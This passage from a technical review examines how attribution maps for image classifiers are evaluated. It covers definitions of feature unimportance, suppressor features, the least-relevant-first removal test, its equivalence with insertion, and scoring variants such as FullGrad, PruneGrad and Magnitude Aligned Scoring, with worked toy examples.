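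In their first application, a model of loan defaults, they set each applicant's top-ranked features to the average, and the predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking than with the observational one. In their second, a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, the observational ranking recovered more of the 40. They recommend being true to the model for most explanations, since people usually want the model explained. Observational scores don't fully match the data definition, because Wilming and colleagues showed in 2023 that the suppressor gets a non-zero score under both kinds.

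The data definition also has difficulty with interactions. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) uses the XOR of two fair coin flips as the label, so each coin is independent of the label although the two together determine it. A rule that allows scores only for features individually related to the label would forbid a score for either coin. *cc-Shapley* (2026) makes the same objection to remedies that relate each feature to the label separately. One could instead ask whether a feature adds information once all the others are known, but this makes the suppressor important again. It also makes both of two identical copies of an informative feature unimportant, which is another form of the OR problem.

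*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) proposes PatternLocal, a method that aims to keep suppressors out of the map while still explaining the model. PatternLocal approximates the model near one input with a linear function and measures how each feature varies with that function's output. It uses this output instead of the true label because using the label would "explain the task, not the model". In a toy example, the inputs are $x_1 = s_1 + d$, $x_2 = s_2 - d$ and $x_3 = d$, and the label is the sign of $s_1 s_2$. PatternLocal scores the suppressor $x_3$ at almost zero, while three common methods give it substantial scores.

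But $s_1$, $s_2$ and $d$ are independent and symmetric around zero, so $x_1$ and $x_2$ are each independent of the label as well. By the rule that makes the score of $x_3$ a false positive, the scores of $x_1$ and $x_2$ would also be false positives, and nothing in the example would be important. Calling only the score of $x_3$ a false positive requires a finer definition of unimportance than independence from the label.

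Zhou and colleagues have the opposite problem. They accept that a model's prediction could depend on a white border added to random images, but they then say that any reliance on features unrelated to the label harms performance, so the scores of such features should approach zero as a model improves. This is reasonable for a border unrelated to the rest of the picture but false for a suppressor, since the best model in the example above relies on $x_2$ to improve its performance.

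In photographs, lighting, a translucent watermark or an object in front of the subject could act as a suppressor. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested watermarks on networks that tell cats from dogs. One group of networks was trained on images without watermarks, a second on images where half of each class had one, and a third on images where 80% of the dogs but only 20% of the cats had one. If suppression caused the high scores, the watermark should have scored clearly higher for the second group than for the first. Instead, all five attribution methods gave it high scores for every group, including the first, which had never seen a watermark in training. The relation between watermark and class during training explained at most 3% of the variation in the scores. Clark and colleagues attribute the high scores mainly to visually prominent structures such as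 edges.

This makes suppression a poor default explanation for a high score on an uninformative region. Some of these scores may still correctly reflect what affects the model's output, though. For networks trained without watermarks, the probability of ranking a random dog image above a random cat image fell from about 0.90 to 0.87 when half of the test images had a watermark, so the watermark must have influenced some of their outputs.

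Haufe and colleagues accept that there can be several correct notions of explanation. They write that a developer who wants to delete unused inputs needs to know which features the model uses, whereas a physician may need to know whether a feature has any biological relevance.

### The definition that fits the question

Whether a pixel is unimportant to the network's output depends on the function $f$, which rules out the definition based on the label. That definition would not count it as an error if a map missed an input that changes the prediction. The other three definitions still disagree with each other. The table shows this for OR and XOR at (1, 1), where removing an input means replacing it with 0. The inputs are fair coin flips, and each function's output is also the true label. The last column is for an input that the model ignores even though it is related to the label.

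| An input is unimportant if it | OR input | XOR input | Suppressor | Ignored input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| has no effect alone | unimportant | important | important | unimportant |
| has no effect in any combination | important | important | important | unimportant |
| is dispensable | unimportant | unimportant | important | unimportant |
| is uninformative | important | unimportant | unimportant | important |

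Of the three definitions, the one that fits is that a pixel is unimportant if it has no effect in any combination with other pixels. Someone who looks at the dark areas of a map concludes that none of those pixels mattered, and only this definition ensures that pixels that are each unimportant are also unimportant together.

This standard is demanding. A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels, so checking one pixel fully means trying $2^{50{,}175}$ sets of the others. A pixel counts as important even if it affects the output only when almost all the others are gone, so perhaps few pixels would meet the standard for a real network. Whether a pixel meets it can also depend on the value used to replace removed pixels. A removal test tries one set of pixels at each step, so it can directly support only the weaker claim that those pixels are dispensable while the rest of the image is present.

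The definition also leaves out what the network uses a pixel for. Under this definition, sex is important to the diagnostic model that subtracts the baseline, but the clinician still needs the patient data to learn that the disease is equally common in men and women.

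## Removing the least important pixels first

LeRF removes a growing share of the lowest-scoring pixels, for example 10%, then 20%, and records the change in the output at each stage.

### The procedure

For one network and one attribution method, the test goes as follows:

1. Run the network on an image $x$ and note the class it is most confident in. Call the output for that class $f(x)$.
2. Compute the attribution map for that class.
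3. Sort the pixels by score, lowest first.
4. Replace the lowest $k$ percent with the replacement value, for instance black. Call the altered image $x_k$.
5. Run the same network, with its weights unchanged, on $x_k$. Read off the output for the original class, even if the network now prefers another one.
6. Record the size of the change as a fraction of the original output.
7. Average this fraction over all images, which gives one point on a curve.
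8. Repeat steps 4 to 7 for larger values of $k$, then draw the same curve for other methods and for a random order.

For $N$ images $x^{(1)}, \dots, x^{(N)}$, the height of the curve at $k$ is

$$D(k) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\left| f(x^{(i)}) - f(x^{(i)}_k) \right|}{\left| f(x^{(i)}) \right|}$$

A low curve is good because it means the output changes little when the lowest-scored pixels are removed. Suppose the output for "junco" is 8 on the intact photograph, 7.6 without the lowest-scored 10% of the pixels, and 6 without the lowest-scored half. The fractional changes are 0.05 and 0.25. If removing a random half lowers the output to 2, a change of 0.75, the map has done much better than chance on this image.

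Because $D$ uses the absolute value, a rise in the output counts against the map as much as a fall does, and the two don't cancel out. If the output rises from 10 to 12 for one image and falls from 10 to 8 for another, the average signed change is 0, but $D$ is 0.2.

All the curves start at 0 and meet again at $k = 100$, where every removal order gives the same black image, so methods can differ only in between. GradCAM sets negative values to zero, so a large part of its map may be tied for the lowest score. The start of its curve then depends on how the program sorts the tied pixels.

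### Which output to record

The formula doesn't specify what kind of output $f$ is. The last layer of a classifier produces a raw score for each class, called a logit, and the softmax function converts these into probabilities that add up to 1. Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities. Suppose a network with two classes gives them logits of 10 and 6, so the first class has a probability of 98%. Removing some pixels might lower the logits to 5 and 1, which halves the first logit but leaves the probability at 98%. Removing others might raise the second logit to 10 without changing the first, so the probability drops to 50% even though the fractional change in the first logit is 0.

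Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, recommend recording probabilities or accuracy in removal tests instead of logits. They show that adding the same function of the image to every logit leaves the classifier's probabilities unchanged, so a single logit is meaningless on its own. They also show that one can treat a logit as the logarithm of an unnormalised density, a measure of how typical the image is of its class. The change in the logit then measures how much less typical the altered image is, and they argue that this describes an implicit model of the images rather than the classifier.

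Their earlier paper, *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, uses the fractional change but does not specify whether it is measured in logits or probabilities. It reports an average fractional change of 1.12 for MNIST. A probability that starts above 0.5 cannot change by more than its original value, which is a fractional change of 1, so these figures almost certainly come from logits.

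Other versions of the test record only whether the predicted class changes. *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* (2020) removes pixels until the class changes and uses the amount removed as the result. When the least important pixels go first, a larger amount is better. The paper also compares each map with maps that the same method produced for other images, which is a more demanding control than a random order. These maps have similar values and texture, so a map can beat them only if it fits its own image better, whereas it might beat scattered random pixels just by being smooth. The paper also advises comparing methods in pairs, because results vary widely with the size of the region of interest.

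### From a control to a benchmark

Samek and colleagues designed their framework for any ordering of the pixels, including lowest-scoring first. Binder, Montavon and colleagues (2016), in *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers*, plotted the results of removing pixels in both directions. Using 5,000 test images from CIFAR-10, they replaced pixels one at a time with a random colour, either highest-scoring first, lowest-scoring first or in random order. They expected the class score to fall fastest with highest-first removal and slowest with lowest-first removal, and they report that highest-first removal did produce the fastest fall.

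Binder and colleagues used signed maps, so lowest-first removal began with pixels that counted against the class. They used the reversed curve only as a control. When they later compared variants of their method on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and the MIT Places scene dataset, they removed the highest-scoring pixels first.

Ikeno and Hara (2018), in *Maximizing Invariant Data Perturbation with Stochastic Optimization*, tested attribution maps by changing only the low-scoring pixels, following an earlier set-up by Hara and colleagues. They took 200 animal photographs, turned the lowest-scoring pixels grey and counted how often VGG16's predicted class changed. With their own method, the predicted class hardly ever changed even when half of the pixels were grey, a better result than any of the nine methods they compared it with. Replacing the pixels with black or white gave similar results.

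Their method looks for the largest changes to the image that leave the predicted class the same. It gives each input value $x_i$ a margin $w_i$ and solves

$$\max_{w} \sum_i w_i \quad \text{such that the class of } x + r \text{ stays the same whenever } |r_i| \leq w_i \text{ for all } i$$

with an upper limit on each margin. The score is $-w_i$, so an input that can vary widely gets a low score. Since all inputs may vary at once, the definition takes account of combinations. The algorithm only checks 32 random variations at each step, however, so it does not guarantee that the class stays the same everywhere within the margins.

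This favors the method, because it searches for pixels that can change without changing the class, and the test then changes those pixels and checks the class. The result is evidence that the half of the pixels Ikeno and Hara left in place was usually enough for the network to give the same answer. It less directly supports their stronger conclusion that the method identified the relevant parts of the images.

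In 2019, *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* made LeRF its main pixel test, and Khakzar and colleagues adopted the test and called what it reveals specificity. LeRF and MoRF have both since become standard. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) defines both, but analyses MoRF in the main text and LeRF in an appendix. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) calls them the two most common strategies and uses them to rank eight attribution methods.

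### The argument for reversing the order

*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* introduced both the reversed benchmark and a new attribution method, FullGrad. The method starts from a property of ReLU networks. If such a network has no biases, the constants that a layer adds to its weighted sums, then doubling the input doubles the output, and the output equals the sum of every input value times its gradient. With biases $b_j$, the exact decomposition is

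$$f(x) = \sum_i x_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} + \sum_j b_j \frac{\partial f}{\partial b_j}$$

Input×Gradient uses only the first sum. In a convolutional layer, each term of the second sum belongs to a position in the image, so these terms also form maps. FullGrad takes the absolute values of the maps from both sums, rescales each map to lie between 0 and 1, stretches it to the size of the image and adds the results. A low score means that a pixel's own term and the bias terms around it are all small in magnitude.

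Srinivas and Fleuret first tried replacing the highest-scoring pixels in ImageNet photographs with black and measuring the change in VGG-16's output. For several attribution methods, the output changed about as much as it did when random pixels were removed. They attributed this to artefacts, because black pixels create sharp edges that were not in the photograph, and random removal scatters these edges across the image. A hundred isolated black pixels have 400 sides facing the original image, while a 10 by 10 black square has only 40.

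Removing pixels can create artificial edges that confuse the network, which improves a map's score in a test that rewards large changes in output and worsens it in a test that rewards small ones. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore argue that removing the lowest-scoring pixels first partially separates the effect of these artefacts from that of losing important pixels. However, this reversed test may favour maps whose low-scoring pixels lie close together.

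The reversed test used the ImageNet validation set and a VGG-16 with batch normalisation, a step that standardises the values inside the network. It compared FullGrad with GradCAM, input gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and random removal. Removing the pixels that FullGrad scored lowest changed the output least. Random removal was included to estimate the effect of artefacts, but the estimate is rough because a random selection also removes pixels that the network needs.

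The ImageNet results are curves without a table of values, but the supplement tabulates the same kind of test on MNIST. The figures are average fractional changes, so lower is better:

| Share removed | Random | Gradient | Integrated Gradients | FullGrad | FullGrad without absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| 70% | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0.004 | 0.08 | 0.34 |
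| 90% | 1.12 | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.63 |

Here Integrated Gradients beats FullGrad. Srinivas and Fleuret suspect this is because MNIST pixels are essentially black or white and removed pixels become black. That would explain the perfect score at 50%. With a black baseline, the black background scores 0 and, if the ranking ignores signs, is removed first. Replacing black pixels with black changes nothing, so the curve stays flat until the test reaches the digit. In that case, the 0 in the table is very weak evidence about whether the network uses the background.

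Post-processing also affects FullGrad's results. Taking absolute values improved its MNIST scores in this test, but made it worse at turning an 8 into a 3 by removing parts of the digit. Srinivas and Fleuret also found that a version without the rescaling did better on MNIST, but not on ImageNet or CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They say that their standard version suits the removal and retraining tests, and advise users to choose the post-processing according to the metric that matters for their application. FullGrad's lead on ImageNet is therefore partly the result of choosing post-processing that suits the test.

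### PruneGrad and the contrast with retraining

Khakzar and colleagues proposed a method called PruneGrad, which simplifies the network before computing a gradient. For a single image, it estimates how much the output would change if neuron $i$ had the value 0 instead of its actual value $n_i$:

$$\left| \frac{\partial f}{\partial n_i}\, n_i \right|$$

PruneGrad switches off the neurons with the lowest estimates and uses the remaining network's gradient with respect to the pixels as its map. A neuron here is a single value at a single position in a layer, and the selection is different for every image. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Khakzar and colleagues allowed an average output change of 15%, which let them switch off 70% of the neurons. They could switch off roughly half without changing the output.

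The estimate is made separately for each neuron, so it can be wrong for neurons that can replace each other, like the inputs in the OR example. The pruning applies the same idea as LeRF to neurons instead of pixels. Khakzar and colleagues note this similarity and say PruneGrad's success on the pixel test agrees with the intuition behind the pruning.

They ran the pixel test with a small ResNet-8 on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-50 on Birdsnap (bird photographs in 500 classes), and a ResNet-50 on the ImageNet validation set. They used pruning only to produce the maps and ran the test on the original network. The other methods were GradCAM, RectGrad, Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation, Input×Gradient and the plain gradient. RectGrad is a stricter version of Guided Backpropagation that passes a gradient back through a neuron only if the gradient times the neuron's value exceeds a threshold.

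Khakzar and colleagues report that PruneGrad was the best at estimating unimportant pixels. They took the idea of removing the least important pixels first, and the argument for it, from the FullGrad paper, but they did not include FullGrad in their comparison. Each method came first in its own paper, and neither paper shows whether PruneGrad or FullGrad is better.

The outcome was different with ROAR, for which Khakzar and colleagues removed the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the pixels and trained three new networks for each level and method. The eight methods required 120 networks per dataset, and they left out ImageNet because it would have taken too much computation. On CIFAR-10 and Birdsnap, PruneGrad and GradCAM both did far better than the older gradient methods, but GradCAM beat PruneGrad. Only a variant called PruneGrad-Mid, which computes its map at a late layer of the network and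 enlarges it, beat GradCAM.

Khakzar and colleagues suspect the texture of the maps is responsible. PruneGrad's maps are grainy, so removing the top pixels leaves small pieces of each feature visible between the removed pixels, and a new network can learn from these pieces. GradCAM and PruneGrad-Mid enlarge a coarse map, so they cover features completely. If so, GradCAM's advantage over PruneGrad comes more from covering whole features than from locating them.

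The LeRF test and ROAR differ in the order of removal, but also in that the LeRF test used the original network, whereas ROAR trained new ones. The results therefore don't establish that PruneGrad is better at finding unimportant pixels and GradCAM at finding important ones. A MoRF test on the original network would have separated the effect of removal order from that of retraining. The abstract's claim that the method performs better than others "across all evaluations" is true only if PruneGrad and PruneGrad-Mid count as one method.

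Khakzar and colleagues also present their removal results as curves without tabulated values. In both 2019 papers, the authors' own method does best in the LeRF comparison on photographs, but without exact values a reader cannot tell how secure either lead is.

### Networks with built-in attribution maps

Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2021), in *Convolutional Dynamic Alignment Networks for Interpretable Classifications*, used LeRF on networks that produce their own maps. Each layer in these networks calculates its weights from its input. For a given image, the whole network therefore amounts to multiplying the input by one matrix $W(x)$, and the score for class $j$ is

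$$\sum_i W_{ji}(x)\, x_i$$

Each term is one input value's contribution, and together these contributions form the built-in map. The design limits the size of the weights, so the network can only reach a high score if the weights match the input. Training therefore pushes the weights to align with patterns that distinguish the classes.

Böhle and colleagues cite the FullGrad paper for the test and for its argument about artefacts, but they changed the protocol. They removed one pixel at a time and stopped at 25% of the image, which is 256 pixels for CIFAR-10 and 1,024 for TinyImagenet, a set of 64 by 64 pixel images in 200 classes. They plotted the average probability of the target class instead of a fractional change. Contributions can be negative, so the first pixels removed are often evidence against the class, and Böhle and colleagues expected the probability to rise at first or stay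 about the same. The FullGrad formula would count such a rise as an error, so results from the two protocols are not comparable.

The replacement value is also unusual because it matches no real colour. These networks receive each pixel as six numbers: the red, green and blue values, and 1 minus each of them. Removal sets all six to 0, whereas even a black pixel has three 1s. A removed pixel contributes exactly 0 itself, but its absence can still change the weights that the network applies to other pixels.

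Böhle and colleagues report that the built-in maps did well on both datasets. When the highest-scoring pixels were removed first instead, the probability fell fastest with the built-in maps. In the LeRF test on CIFAR-10, however, occlusion maps, which score each patch of the image by how much the output changes when that patch is covered, were about as good. On a conventional ResNet-56, only the occlusion maps matched the results that the built-in maps achieved on their own network.

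Böhle and colleagues point out that occlusion directly estimates what happens when pixels disappear, so it should do well. They repeat this in *Optimising for Interpretability* (Böhle, Fritz and Schiele, 2021), an extended version with more efficient networks and very similar results. Methods that already resemble the test, as Ikeno and Hara's does, can therefore achieve a good LeRF curve more easily.

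The curve also depends on how stable the network is. Böhle and colleagues trained several CIFAR-10 networks with a penalty on large entries in $W(x)$. A small penalty improved the LeRF curve, but a strong one made the predictions less stable and the curve worse, even though the maps kept getting better at locating the right picture in a grid of nine. A steep curve can therefore come from an unstable network as well as from a bad map, so comparing attribution methods is only fair if they all explain the same network.

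## What the removal curve measures

Khakzar and colleagues take a low LeRF curve as evidence of high specificity. This can be checked on maps A and B of the 100-pixel image, whose errors are known. Map A has a specificity of 0.94 but misses 5 of the 20 important pixels, while map B misses none but has a specificity of only 0.5.

### The curves for Maps A and B

Suppose a network's output is the share of the 20 important pixels still in the image. The output is 1 for the intact image, 0.95 with one important pixel missing and 0 with all 20 missing. Within each map, all high-scoring pixels share one score and all low-scoring pixels share another, and the test breaks ties at random.

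Map A gives low scores to 80 pixels, 5 of them important. On average, one in 16 removals takes away an important pixel, so the expected output after $k$ removals is $1 - k/320$ until the low-scoring pixels run out at $k = 80$. Map B's 40 low-scoring pixels include no important ones, so the output stays at 1 until $k = 40$. After that, the test removes pixels at random from the 60 high-scoring ones, a third of which are important, and the expected output is $(100 - k)/60$.

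| Pixels removed | Map A | Map B | Random order | Perfect order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.95 | 1.0 | 0.85 | 1.0 |
| 40 | 0.875 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 1.0 |
| 60 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 1.0 |
| 80 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 1.0 |
| 90 | 0.375 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

The curves cross near $k = 49$. Up to that point the map with the much lower specificity does better.

Early in the test, the output can fall only if an important pixel was ranked near the bottom, so this part of the curve detects false negatives. Map B's 40 false positives affect the curve only later, when the test reaches the high-scoring pixels. Important pixels are tied with false positives there, so some important pixels are removed before false positives. After 80 pixels are removed, on average 13 of the remaining 20 are false positives that should have been removed before the important pixels.

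For this network, one can convert the curve into the ratios of the four-cell table. Let $n$ be the number of pixels, $m$ the number of important ones and $D(k)$ the fractional change in output. The removed pixels include $m\,D(k)$ important ones, so if we call the removed pixels low-scoring and the rest high-scoring,

$$\text{specificity} = \frac{k - m\,D(k)}{n - m} \qquad \text{negative predictive value} = 1 - \frac{m\,D(k)}{k}$$

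At any fixed $k$, a smaller change means a higher specificity, as Khakzar and colleagues assume. But the test imposes this cut-off, and the map's own division into high and low scores may lie elsewhere. At $k = 40$, the specificity is 0.47 for Map A and 0.5 for Map B. No ranking could exceed 0.5 at this cut-off, so Map B appears perfect. At $k = 80$, Map A has the higher specificity, 0.94 compared with 0.83 for Map B.

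Summarising the curve in one number hides the crossing. Over the whole range, the output averages 0.775 for Map A and 0.70 for Map B, compared with 0.90 for a perfect order and 0.50 for a random one. If the test stops early and the average covers only the range tested, Map B has the higher average for every stopping point up to about $k = 70$.

Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, point out that removal tests treat features as if they acted independently, which is true only of linear additive models. Suppose the network needs just 15 of the 20 important pixels to give its full output. Map A's curve then stays at 1 until $k = 80$, because the 15 important pixels that the map scores high are enough. The test misses the map's five false negatives, although each of those pixels would matter if some of the other important pixels were missing.

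### The equivalence with insertion

An insertion test starts from a blank image and adds the original pixels back, highest-scoring first. A good map makes the output rise quickly. If the blank image is made of the replacement values that LeRF uses, the two tests produce the same images, because removing the lowest-scoring $k$ pixels from the original gives the same image as adding the highest-scoring $n - k$ pixels to the blank one. Gevaert and colleagues use this identity to define insertion. The two output curves are therefore mirror images, and their averages over the full range are equal.

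*READ* (Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues, 2026) leaves out LeRF for this reason and evaluates its maps with insertion and MoRF. The maps explain video classifiers that read a clip piece by piece and keep a running summary of it. One version of the tests replaces the removed regions with the average of the clip. Another feeds the network only the regions that remain, so it needs no replacement value.

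The argument is correct, but the experiment doesn't test the removal of only the lowest-scored sixteenth of the regions. It inserts between one and fourteen sixteenths, which corresponds to removing between fifteen and two sixteenths. If a map places an important region in the lowest sixteenth, the first step of LeRF would reveal the error, whereas this experiment can only measure the damage combined with the effect of removing the next sixteenth.

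Trędowicz and colleagues also combine the two tests into a summary score by subtracting the area under the MoRF curve from the area under the insertion curve. For regions within each frame of Something-Something v2, a set of video clips of people handling objects, READ scores 0.364 and Integrated Gradients 0.205. They report that the two methods had similar insertion areas and that READ's advantage came from MoRF. Because insertion and LeRF are equivalent over the matching range, LeRF would also show little difference between the methods there. A reader who saw only the summary score could wrongly conclude that READ's low-scoring regions are much safer to ignore than those of Integrated Gradients.

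Published comparisons often use different replacement values for insertion and LeRF, so the two tests are no longer equivalent. According to Walker, Simon and colleagues in *Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment*, the usual insertion test starts from a blurred image and the usual deletion test ends with a black one. In *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026), a new method, SEAMS, clearly beats Integrated Gradients on insertion into a grey image, but does not differ significantly from it on the version of LeRF from *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. If both tests had used the same replacement values, range and measure of output, they would have given the same result, because the network would have received the same images.

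Changing only the range of pixels removed can reverse which map leads. Gevaert and colleagues classify LeRF as a test of the low end of the map and highest-first insertion as a test of the high end. This distinction disappears over the full range, so it makes sense only for tests that stop early. With 15 pixels removed from the 100-pixel image, Map B leads 1.0 to 0.95. With 15 pixels inserted, which is the same as 85 removed, Map A leads 0.56 to 0.25.

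### Whether the high-scoring pixels suffice

Every LeRF image is also an insertion image, so a flat curve can also mean that the remaining pixels are enough to produce the output. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* analyses LeRF in these terms, treating the result as dependent on how much class information the remaining pixels contain after the gaps have been filled.

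*Interpreting Interpretations* (Wang, Mardziel and colleagues, 2020) connects MoRF with necessity and LeRF with sufficiency. A ranking is good for necessity if removing a few top inputs destroys the output, and good for sufficiency if a few top inputs are enough to produce it. The paper extends the OR example, $f = \max(x_1, x_2)$ at (1, 1), with a third input $x_3$ that the function ignores. The table gives the output after one, two and three removals for each of the paper's three rankings.

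| Ranking, highest first | MoRF | LeRF |
|---|---|---|
| $x_3, x_2, x_1$ | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| $x_1, x_3, x_2$ | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| $x_1, x_2, x_3$ | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |

Wang and colleagues object that MoRF gives the same result to the ranking that puts the useless $x_3$ first and the one that starts with $x_1$. LeRF separates those two, but it gives the same result to $x_1, x_3, x_2$ and $x_1, x_2, x_3$, although the first places an input that does nothing above one that can determine the output. Once $x_1$ is in place, nothing else is needed, so the order of the rest does not affect the result. In Wang and colleagues' experiments on image classifiers, some methods did well on necessity and others on sufficiency, but no method was best at both.

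DeYoung and colleagues (2020) measure sufficiency for text as the fall in output when only the top features remain. This is a single point on a LeRF curve if the test treats missing words as LeRF treats missing pixels, so the result depends on how many words the test keeps. In the pixel example, keeping 20 pixels gives a fall of 0.25 for Map A and 0.67 for Map B, while keeping 60 gives a fall of 0.125 for Map A and 0 for Map B.

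If the other pixels are sufficient, that implies only that the low-scoring pixels are dispensable, which may be all that someone compressing an image wants to know.

### Evidence against the class

So far the important pixels have all supported the class. Now take an additive network in which 20 pixels raise the class score by 1 each, 10 lower it by 0.5 each and the other 70 do nothing. The intact image scores 15. A map that gives every pixel its exact signed contribution contains no errors.

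If the test sorts by signed score, it first removes the 10 pixels that count against the class. The class score rises from 15 to 20, so $D$ is 0.33 at $k = 10$ and stays there until $k = 80$. If the test sorts by absolute value, it removes the 70 idle pixels first, and $D$ is 0 until $k = 70$. The same map can look bad or perfect at the start of the curve, depending on the sorting rule, which papers do not always describe.

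Setting the negative scores to 0 changes the curve again, because the 10 opposing pixels are now tied with the 70 idle ones. At $k = 40$, $D$ is about 0.17 on average. This time the curve does show an error in the map, which scores the opposing pixels at 0 even though the network uses them.

Wang and colleagues rank only the pixels with positive scores and add them one by one to a blank image. They never add pixels scored at 0 or below. Once all the positive pixels are in place, the image is the same one LeRF would give after removing all the others. The method therefore tests the low-scoring pixels at just one point and cannot show where among them an error lies.

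One could also record only falls in the output. The signed ranking then does very well, but the test shows only whether any of the removed pixels supported the class. Trędowicz and colleagues give a practical example with COIN, a set of instructional videos. They kept the highest-ranked frames and replaced the others with the average of the clip. When they kept a moderate number of frames, the network classified the clips more accurately than with every frame visible. Some of the low-ranked frames had evidently been leading it to wrong answers. A user who wants better predictions can drop these frames, but they did matter to the network.

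### Effects that cancel

The same network shows how a flat curve can hide the removal of important pixels. Whether pixels are sorted by signed score or by absolute value, the first $k = 85$ removed are the 70 idle pixels, all 10 opposing ones and 5 of the supporting ones. The opposing pixels had lowered the score by 5 in total and the 5 supporting ones had raised it by 5, so the score is back at 15 and $D$ is 0, although 15 of the removed pixels affect the output.

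Here the earlier part of the curve reveals the problem, since $D$ reached 0.33 before it returned to 0. A worse map can produce a curve without this clear sign. Suppose 15 of the supporting pixels score 1 and all other pixels score 0, so that 5 supporting and 10 opposing pixels are tied with the 70 idle ones. Random tie-breaking removes about two opposing pixels for each supporting one, so their effects roughly balance and the expected score stays at 15 until $k = 85$. The effects don't balance exactly in individual random orders, but the average $D$ peaks at only about 0.07. This map has 15 false negatives, yet its curve is much flatter than that of the map without errors.

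Taking the absolute value in $D$ does not reveal effects that cancel within one image, because the network adds them up before the test measures its output. A practical check is to also remove small random groups of low-scoring pixels, since opposite effects are unlikely to cancel in every group.

Cancellation can also happen earlier, within the score of a single pixel or region. Trędowicz and colleagues note that a region may score low in their method because no part of the network contributes evidence there, or because different parts contribute opposing evidence. They divide the signed sum of the contributions by the sum of their absolute values and multiply the score by the square of this ratio. For contributions of 3 and −2, the sum is 1 and the ratio is 1/5, so the score drops from 1 to 0.04. This makes the maps sparser, but it also gives a region with conflicting evidence nearly the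 same score as a region with no evidence.

It is unclear whether the adjustment improves the ranking. When Trędowicz and colleagues weakened it, results generally improved in tests that replace removed regions with the clip average. In tests that leave those regions out, the ranking of frames improved but the ranking of regions within frames got worse. They kept the stronger setting to use one configuration everywhere.

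### Order and magnitude

LeRF uses the scores only to rank the pixels. A map that scores the 20 important pixels 1.0 and the 80 unimportant ones 0.9 therefore produces the perfect curve in the table above, even though it would look almost uniformly bright and its specificity at a threshold of 0.5 would be 0. Sarpong and Commey accordingly list insertion and deletion areas as measures of the quality of the ranking.

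Wang and colleagues proposed an early remedy called proportionality. They take two groups of pixels with the same total score, one from the top of the ranking and one from the bottom, and remove each group separately. Because the groups have equal total scores, removing either should change the output by the same amount. In the map with scores of 1.0 and 0.9, roughly the top 49 pixels hold half of the total score and the bottom 51 hold the other half. The top group includes every important pixel, so removing it lowers the output to 0, while removing the bottom group leaves the output at 1. This is the largest possible difference, so the map fails the test as badly as it can.

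In 2024, Walker and colleagues proposed Magnitude Aligned Scoring (MAS), which compares scores and outputs at every step. Its insertion version adds pixels in descending order of absolute score. Let $o_k$ be the network's output after step $k$, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 without ever falling, and let $s_k$ be the share of the map's total absolute score inserted so far. The result is the average output minus the average distance between the two curves:

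$$\text{MAS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} o_k - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \left| o_k - s_k \right|$$

For the map with scores of 1.0 and 0.9, the first 20 pixels bring the output to 1 but account for only 22% of the total score. The penalty lowers this map's result from 0.90 to 0.51. The result for a map with scores of 1 and 0 stays at 0.90.

Walker and colleagues tested MAS on 1,000 images each from ImageNet and RESISC45, a set of satellite scenes. They added a constant to every score in a map, which washes out the map without changing the order of the scores. As expected, the results of the five older measures stayed the same, while those of all three versions of MAS changed. In one photograph of a warplane, ordinary insertion gave 0.992 for a variant of Integrated Gradients and 0.975 for Guided Backpropagation. MAS subtracted a penalty of 0.183 for the first map, which was noisier, and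 0.067 for the second. This reversed their ranking, with final scores of 0.809 and 0.908.

That reversal is a gain only if the noise consists of false positives. Walker and colleagues infer this from the look of the maps and the similar insertion results, without an independent record of which pixels the network ignored. The map that benefits also comes from Guided Backpropagation, whose map of a junco did not change when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the network's weights. MAS ranked methods more consistently across images than most of the older measures did, but that does not show the ranking is right.

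MAS does not measure specificity either. Applied to the expected insertion curves of Maps A and B, with scores of 1 and 0, it gives 0.65 to Map A and 0.70 to Map B, whereas plain insertion gives 0.775 and 0.70. MAS does not penalize Map B because the output rises exactly in proportion to the cumulative share of the score: every high-scoring pixel has the same score and, on average, the same effect. In individual random orders the proportionality is less exact and Map B's result drops to about 0.66, still no worse than Map A's. The 40 false positives add no further penalty, since MAS tests whether scores are proportional to effects along the ranking, not whether each unimportant pixel has a low score.

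### What to report with a curve

A LeRF curve needs a random-order curve for comparison, because if the network barely reacts to missing pixels, every map gets a flat curve. *EvalAttAI* (2023) plots random removal and insertion alongside the attribution methods, and also shows the curves normalised by the random one.

Removing scattered random pixels is a weak baseline, however. In MoRF tests on VGG-16 with ImageNet, Wang and Wang found that removing random pixels at first lowered the output faster than removing the pixels GradCAM scored highest. Removing a random subset of GradCAM's top-ranked pixels lowered the output faster than either GradCAM's own order or a fully random one, so both the isolation of the removed pixels and their content contributed to the fall. In LeRF, the effect of isolation makes the random curve look worse than it should. Removing whole patches in random order would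 be a fairer comparison, as would removing pixels in the order given by the same method's maps of other images.

The description of the test should state whether the ranking uses signed, absolute or clipped scores, and whether a rise in output counts as an error. Sarpong and Commey's ten-item checklist for attribution studies includes the handling of signs and the reference value. It does not include the range of removal or a random order, and without these a claim about low-scoring pixels is hard to assess.

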